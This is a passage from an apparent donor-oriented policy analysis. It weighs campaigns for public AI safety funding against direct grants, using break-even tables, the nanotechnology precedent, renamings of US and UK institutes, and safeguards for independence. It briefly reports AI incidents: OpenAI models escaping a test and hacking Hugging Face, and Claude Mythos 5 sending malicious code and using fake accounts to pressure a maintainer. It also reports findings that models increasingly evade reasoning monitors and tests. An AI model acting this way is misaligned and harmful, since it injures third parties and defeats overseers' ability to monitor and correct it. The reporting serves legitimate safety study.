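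This example gives donors little to copy, because Sunak was personally interested in the subject, wanted Britain to host a summit on it and could act without a vote on a separate bill. An American campaign would need a president or a subcommittee chairman with the same interest. The British money has lasted, however. When ministers launched the institute in November 2023, they promised to continue its 2024/25 funding each year for the rest of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money. A different government seems to have broadly kept that promise, given the £60 million a year.

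### What a $2 million campaign would need to win

The earlier break-even formula shows which proposed sums for CAISI could justify a $2 million campaign. The table uses a quality discount of 0.3 and measures each increase from $10 million, except for the administration's request, where it uses the administration's own figure of $17 million.

| Budget for CAISI | Extra per year | Rise in probability needed, 1 year of money | 3 years of money |
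|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, $15M | $5M | Impossible | 44 points |
| House Science bill, $20M, if appropriated | $10M | 67 points | 22 points |
| President's request, $28M | $17M | 39 points | 13 points |
| Obernolte's figure, $100M, if appropriated | $90M | 7.4 points | 2.5 points |

A $2 million campaign for a single year of the president's request is hard to defend, because to break even it would have to raise the chance of success by 39 points when the White House is already asking for the money. Only the threshold in the last row looks easy to reach, and it depends on Congress appropriating every dollar it authorizes. If a $100 million authorization led appropriators to provide $30 million a year, the extra money would be $20 million a year, and the break-even probability over three years would rise from 2.5 to 11 points.

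These thresholds would also rise if the increase came out of NIST's cybersecurity or biotechnology work. If that lowered the discount to 0.2, as in the earlier example, the threshold for one year of the president's request would be 59 points instead of 39.

A smaller campaign has better odds. In the current negotiations, the useful target is the $13 million difference between the House figure and the president's request. Spending $200,000 to brief committee staff would break even if it raised the chance of winning that money by 5 percentage points for one year, or by less than 2 points if the money lasted three years. The campaign could also ask Congress to replace "up to" with "no less than", which would cost Congress nothing.

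### Incidents, companies and the White House

The main proposals for CAISI's budget came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, so the incident alone does not explain politicians' interest in CAISI. The president requested $28 million in April, the House committee approved $15 million in May, and Obernolte proposed $100 million in June.

The disclosure came a day before a House hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Obernolte cited it there as proof that CAISI's work was urgent, and Kratsios agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said people who can test advanced models earn much more in the private sector, and he wanted CAISI to attract them for temporary tours of duty. His remarks are useful for advocates to quote to appropriators, but they are poor evidence that advocates changed anyone's mind, because the administration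 had requested the increase three months earlier.

The White House's own plans explain that request better than the incident or the April letter does. NIST justifies the increase as part of carrying out the July 2025 AI Action Plan, and agencies started drafting their 2027 budgets in spring 2025. If advocates influenced the $28 million, they probably did so through the plan in 2025, about a year before the request became public.

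The final bill for 2027 will better show what the incident changed. If Congress settles near $15 million, even an AI system breaking into another company did little for CAISI's budget. If Congress provides more than $28 million, the incident is a more likely cause than an April letter that named no sum. Lobbying for rare diseases worked best when it coincided with news about the disease, so the letter and the incident may also have worked together. In that case, a donor would get the most from funding a group that already had a draft paragraph and a specific figure when the incident happened.

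AI companies have also supported CAISI. In October 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation and an industry association, which asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Congress still hadn't done so two years later. None of the four companies signed the April 2026 letter about funding. This suggests that they wanted a permanent federal testing body more than a large one, though they may have lobbied for its budget in private.

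Companies have their own reasons to want a federal body. A favourable government test can reassure customers, and dealing with one national institute is easier than dealing with fifty states. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would reduce companies' dealings with the states, because it combines a permanent CAISI with a ban on many state AI laws. That could bring company lobbyists onto the advocates' side and greatly improve the campaign's odds. But the break-even formula would count only CAISI's extra money as the result, which leaves out the loss of those state laws. If a donor thinks the laws prevent more harm than the extra money would, they should want the campaign to fail.

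## Whether state money brings state priorities

A campaign can win all the money it asks for and still disappoint its donor, because officials decide what the money pays for. Even years after the campaign has ended, they can rewrite a programme's stated mission, choose different topics, restrict what its researchers publish or replace the people in charge. All of these changes enter the break-even formula through the quality discount q.

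Critics of public funding often cite nanotechnology, which was Habryka's one named example of a field that government money had derailed.

### How nanotechnology changed its meaning

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything the laws of physics allow by bonding atoms one at a time. Kaiser (2006) writes in *Notes toward a Nanotech Timeline* that many people credited the book with introducing the word "nanotechnology", though a Japanese researcher had used it in the mid-1970s. Drexler and a small group of supporters kept promoting the idea, and the press covered it heavily.

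*Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007) describes a concerted American effort in the 1990s to win a national research programme, which brought the field a large amount of money. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President Bush signed a law giving it a statutory basis in 2003. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a history written for Open Philanthropy, finds that the initiative's leaders largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of this kind. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* gives carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes as examples, and neither can manufacture a large object to a programmed design. Anyone who had lobbied for public money to develop assemblers would have won a very large budget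 with a q close to zero.

The usual reply is that the officials were right, because public money is better spent elsewhere if an idea is unsound. Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about whether assemblers could work may fully explain the field's slow growth. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. In 2006 the National Research Council could not predict what such manufacturing would achieve, and recommended funding experiments that might settle the question.

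It is also unclear whether public money caused the damage. Muehlhauser suggests, with little confidence, that Drexler's supporters hurt their own cause by seeking publicity before they had done much technical work and by being dismissive of chemists. Chemists then worked to keep them out. The federal programme took over the original field's name but took little else from it. That field had never had much money and survived mainly on philanthropy.

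AI safety is in a better position than molecular nanotechnology was, because some of the most famous AI scientists support it and the leading companies employ people to work on it. But officials could just as easily apply its name to other research, and some alignment theory is as hard to test as assemblers were. A donor who wants the government to fund that kind of theory should take the precedent more seriously than one who wants it to fund interpretability experiments.

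Bioethics fared better. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, including on research centres and fellowships. When courts and government commissions took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had done enough work to be the recognised experts, and they had a lasting influence on the law. Muehlhauser isn't sure how much of this the philanthropy caused. Still, the order of events is a reason to make direct grants first, so that officials have good research to copy when public money arrives.

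### New names in London and Washington

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it said the institute would no longer focus on bias or on disinformation spread by AI. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, published the next month, presents the institute's grants as a way to increase public trust, AI adoption and economic growth. But in the same announcement, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, called alignment and human oversight two of the main open questions in technical AI safety, and the fund invited work on both. Donors worried about discrimination by algorithms therefore lost almost all of the institute's help, while those worried about losing control of AI lost very little.

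The American changes went further. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, recounts a *Wired* report that in early 2025 NIST told scientists working with its AI Safety Institute to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and economic competitiveness. NIST also deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected members to have.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*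 (2025) quotes him as wanting the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre would also look for foreign influence in the AI systems of US adversaries. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the AI industry's main government contact for testing.

In 2025, the word "demonstrable" could have excluded much of alignment research, since a model that hides its goals is dangerous partly because nobody can demonstrate them. It excludes less now, because an official could fairly call loss of control a demonstrated risk after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

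Observers disagreed about how much the first renaming mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's group was campaigning for the institute and had good reason to stress continuity, but CAISI did keep its most important work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic continued their older agreements after renegotiating them to reflect the administration's directives.

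The official language has since moved further in the direction Carvao described. NIST had also set up a consortium of about 200 industry partners to support safe and trustworthy AI. The National (2026) reported that NIST had renamed the group and reoriented it towards "AI innovation and adoption", though its task groups would still work on measurement and evaluation. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST wants to expand CAISI for fiscal 2027 to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Their summary of the planned research covers cyber, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress, but does not mention alignment or loss of control.

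The second renaming, in autumn 2026, probably matters least. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*. The administration uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, to mean AI, so the new name is not evidence of a plan to study machines more intelligent than people.

### What CAISI may publish

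In an executive order on the security of advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

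There was a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals do the same. But a testing body can leave out such details and still publish its conclusions. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help outside researchers and businesses, and praised CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. However, reports on foreign rivals are the easiest for an administration to allow, so the public record could end up consisting mostly of those, which would be misleading.

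The pause lasted past the summer, and Congress began asking about it in August. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Soon afterwards, on 24 November, NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that the centre wanted public comments on draft guidance for measuring *uplift*, the amount by which an AI system increases what its users can do. So CAISI can still publish on methods, but this guidance does not report which models failed testing.

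The administration has resisted other requests for openness. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. It had reached an agreement with a nonprofit in September, after a lawsuit under the freedom of information law.

Secrecy makes public research much less valuable to a donor, because any company or university can use a published test, while a secret one helps only the government and perhaps the company it tested. Suppose secrecy removes two thirds of the value of CAISI's work, so that q falls from 0.3 to 0.1. A $2 million campaign for three years of the president's requested increase would then have to raise the chance of success by 39 percentage points instead of 13.

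### Who runs CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, and replaced him within days. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a department official who thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

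His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI in the meantime and that the Commerce Department expected to name someone within weeks. A department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. More than three months later, CAISI still had no permanent leader.

If the *Post* is right about Burns, the problem goes beyond one appointment. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for one of a few companies. An administration that rejects candidates because of a quarrel with their former employer will struggle to hire the specialists a bigger budget is supposed to pay for.

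The Associated Press also cited two anonymous former officials as saying that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or hold back findings to please the industry. Others, ABC News reported, argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A larger budget might satisfy an advocate who measures success in dollars, but each of those dollars is worth less to a safety donor if the White House can hold back the centre's findings.

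### AI Forge

AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA, the NSF and CAISI, uses the most military language of any public AI safety programme and has some of the best research topics. DARPA introduces it to universities by describing the integration of AI into "warfighting functions", and wants secure and reliable systems to support "American AI dominance". The NSF announced it as a way to speed up AI breakthroughs for national security. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists, 11 are defence or intelligence bodies. The NSF's 2023 safety programme was not framed in military or national security terms.

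The research would be familiar to any alignment researcher. The programme has 15 challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. One is to build sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) on the assumption that the AI agent inside may have learned goals that differ from its operator's. Another is to design tests that remain accurate when an agent realises it is being tested. The interpretability challenges include finding which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions and tracing failures that develop over many steps. These topics are closer to what a safety donor wants than the robots and power grids that dominated the NSF's earlier awards.

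The projects are also larger. Each would get $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, so even the smallest would get twice as much per year as the biggest grants in the 2023 programme provided.

The military purpose affects the details of DARPA's challenges. DARPA wants sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", and controls that act fast enough for military operations. One challenge is to advance AI systems that plan and carry out scientific research. This could add to capabilities, though the challenge also includes finding ways to check results that surpass human expertise. Teams must demonstrate their results to a governing council after 12 months, which disadvantages slow theoretical work. DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months, which could make them better or worse for safety.

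Companies helped choose the topics. Eight leading AI developers attended the January 2026 workshop where officials and companies agreed on the challenges. DARPA says industry neglects these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. If so, the companies helped direct public money to work they would not have funded themselves. But several of them already run interpretability and control teams, so some overlap with their own work is likely.

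DARPA's terms on openness are better than CAISI's recent record would suggest. DARPA intends participants to share their intellectual property with the rest of the forum, preferably under a permissive open-source licence such as the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify the work. But it does not require such a licence, and participants could share code within the forum without publishing it. DARPA also expects to limit key research staff to US citizens and permanent residents, which would keep many foreign researchers at American universities out of leading roles.

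Some people in the field reject military money altogether. They think that armed forces are the most dangerous of the likely misusers of AI, and that making a weapon follow its operator's intentions more reliably does not make the world safer. Supporters reply that armies will build AI systems anyway, and that the systems will be harder to control if alignment researchers don't help. They add that fundamental research has many civilian uses. The disagreement depends mostly on which danger a donor has in mind. A method for stopping an agent from deceiving its operator reduces the risk that AI escapes human control, but it could increase the risk that a government uses obedient AI to seize or abuse power.

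A donor in the first group might judge that two thirds of the money will go to projects worth 0.6 per dollar and the rest to projects worth nothing, which would make q 0.4. A strict count of the NSF's 2023 awards gives about 0.18. The civilian programme's mission statement would appeal more to this donor, but its choice of topics served the donor less well.

### What UK AISI kept publishing

The British institute also works under a security mission, and it has continued to publish findings about misaligned models. In July 2026 one of its tests went wrong when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no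 part in the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

In December 2026 UK AISI followed this with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The institute found that leading models now solve more hard problems without writing reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. Recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor that could see only their actions.

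Neither report does much to promote AI adoption or economic growth. The October report drew attention to a failure in the institute's own testing and reflected badly on Anthropic, a founding partner in the Alignment Project. A body under tight political control would have had several reasons not to publish it. British ministers may have little to lose from this openness, since most of the companies the institute tests are American. Outsiders also cannot see any reports that it chose not to release. Still, the comparison with CAISI suggests that a security mission need not lead to secrecy, since both institutes adopted similar language in 2025 and only one stopped publishing its model evaluations.

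### Whether the new language protected the institutes

Dropping the word "safety" may have helped the American institute survive. In February 2025, *Fortune* discussed the possibility that the new administration would gut it. A year later, the administration asked Congress to more than double its budget while cutting the rest of NIST's laboratories. Britain's institute kept its funding roughly level.

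This evidence doesn't show whether the institutes survived because of their new language or because of their subject. The administration wanted to lead the world in AI and might have kept a testing centre under any name. But topics that the institutes dropped lost funding elsewhere. The NSF, for example, cancelled grants for research on misinformation. An institute that still studied bias and disinformation would have been an easier target for cuts.

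A donor can accept a change of mission in exchange for a better chance that an institute survives. Suppose, with invented figures, that an institute has a q of 0.4 and a 50 percent chance of closing under its old mission, and a q of 0.3 and a 10 percent chance of closing under a new one. The new mission is then worth 0.27 per budgeted dollar (0.3 × 0.9), compared with 0.2 for the old one (0.4 × 0.5). But the old mission is better if the new one removes the research that the donor cares about, because no increase in the chance of survival can make up for that loss.

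### Donors and companies have priorities too

Direct grants also reflect the funder's priorities. Muehlhauser describes how, after a critical report in 1980, conservative foundations in the United States moved money from the legal organisations it faulted to others, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and students. Muehlhauser counts this as a success for the funders, but a grantee who lost support might have described it much as safety researchers describe a change of government.

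Business money influenced priorities more strongly. Some of the earlier conservative law firms depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies. AI companies are similarly unlikely to pay for research that would give them reasons not to sell their products. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

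The useful comparison is therefore between a government's priorities and those of the particular donor or company that would otherwise pay. Donors who make direct grants know their own priorities and can expect them to stay the same after the next election. The researchers they fund can be less sure of this, because a private funder can change its priorities without having to explain the change to a legislature.

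### Safeguards for independence

The effect of political interference on a campaign's value depends on when it comes and how bad it is. The table returns to the $2 million campaign for $20 million a year over five years, with a starting q of 0.3:

| What happens to q | Rise in probability needed |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.3 | 6.7 points |
| Has a 20% chance each year, after the first, of falling to 0.1 for good | 8.5 points |
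| Falls to 0.1 after two years | 11 points |
| Falls to zero after two years | 17 points |
| Is 0.1 from the start | 20 points |

On these figures, an uncertain risk of interference is tolerable, but a programme that starts with the wrong priorities needs three times the increase in the probability of a win. A safeguard that reduced the yearly risk in the second row from 20 to 5 percent would still add about $4.7 million in direct-grant value to a win.

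Multi-year budgets protect researchers from a bad year in the legislature, and British institutions benefit from them more than American ones. They do little to protect a mission, because secure funding gives staff some freedom but also gives it to whoever is in charge. In 2023, Hogarth turned a taskforce meant mainly to promote AI adoption into one that studied AI's dangers, and British ministers later changed UK AISI's remit without needing to change its funding.

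A *statutory mission* is harder to change. CAISI has none, which is why a cabinet secretary could rename and redirect it by announcement. If a law listed alignment and interpretability among CAISI's duties, staff and members of Congress could cite it when officials neglected them. But a law works only if someone enforces it. Federal law requires the NSF to have a National Science Board, and AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) relayed reports that President Trump had fired all of its members on a single day. Congress can also write bad priorities into a statute, and those would be just as hard to remove.

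Peer review makes it harder for politicians to choose individual grants, but reviewers can only judge the proposals that a call invites, and they may have their own priorities. Chemists were among the natural reviewers for nanotechnology and were also the scientists most eager to keep Drexler's supporters out. Who sits on the panels therefore matters as much to a donor as whether panels exist. A new programme could reserve some panel seats for alignment researchers and let a single enthusiastic reviewer save an unusual proposal from rejection.

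*Publication rights* are probably the best value of these safeguards, because they cost little and are easy to check. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with a classified annex for details that would help an attacker. If publication raised q from 0.1 to 0.3, CAISI's existing $10 million budget would be worth an extra $2 million a year in direct grants. A $200,000 effort to win that rule would break even if it raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points and the rule lasted one year, or by a little over 3 points if the rule lasted three years. The effort would have zero leverage, because it would bring in no new public money.

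Sending money to universities offers similar protection. American policy since 1985 has generally left universities free to publish fundamental research unless the government classifies it. Professors with grants usually do not need permission to release a finding, unlike CAISI employees. A campaign choosing between a larger staff for CAISI and a larger grant programme should give this difference some weight, though university researchers may have less access to unreleased models.

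If researchers have several independent funders, they can turn to another when one loses interest. The funders have to be independent in practice, though. CAISI, the NSF and DARPA have separate budgets and staff, but all three answer to the same president and are partners in AI Forge. A British institute, an American agency and a private foundation are much less likely to abandon the same topic in the same year.

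A donor who chooses advocacy can provide part of this protection by holding some money in reserve. With $2 million, the donor could spend $1.7 million on the campaign and keep $300,000 for researchers whose topics a government drops. The reserve could also pay outside groups to test released models and publish their findings, which doesn't require federal permission.
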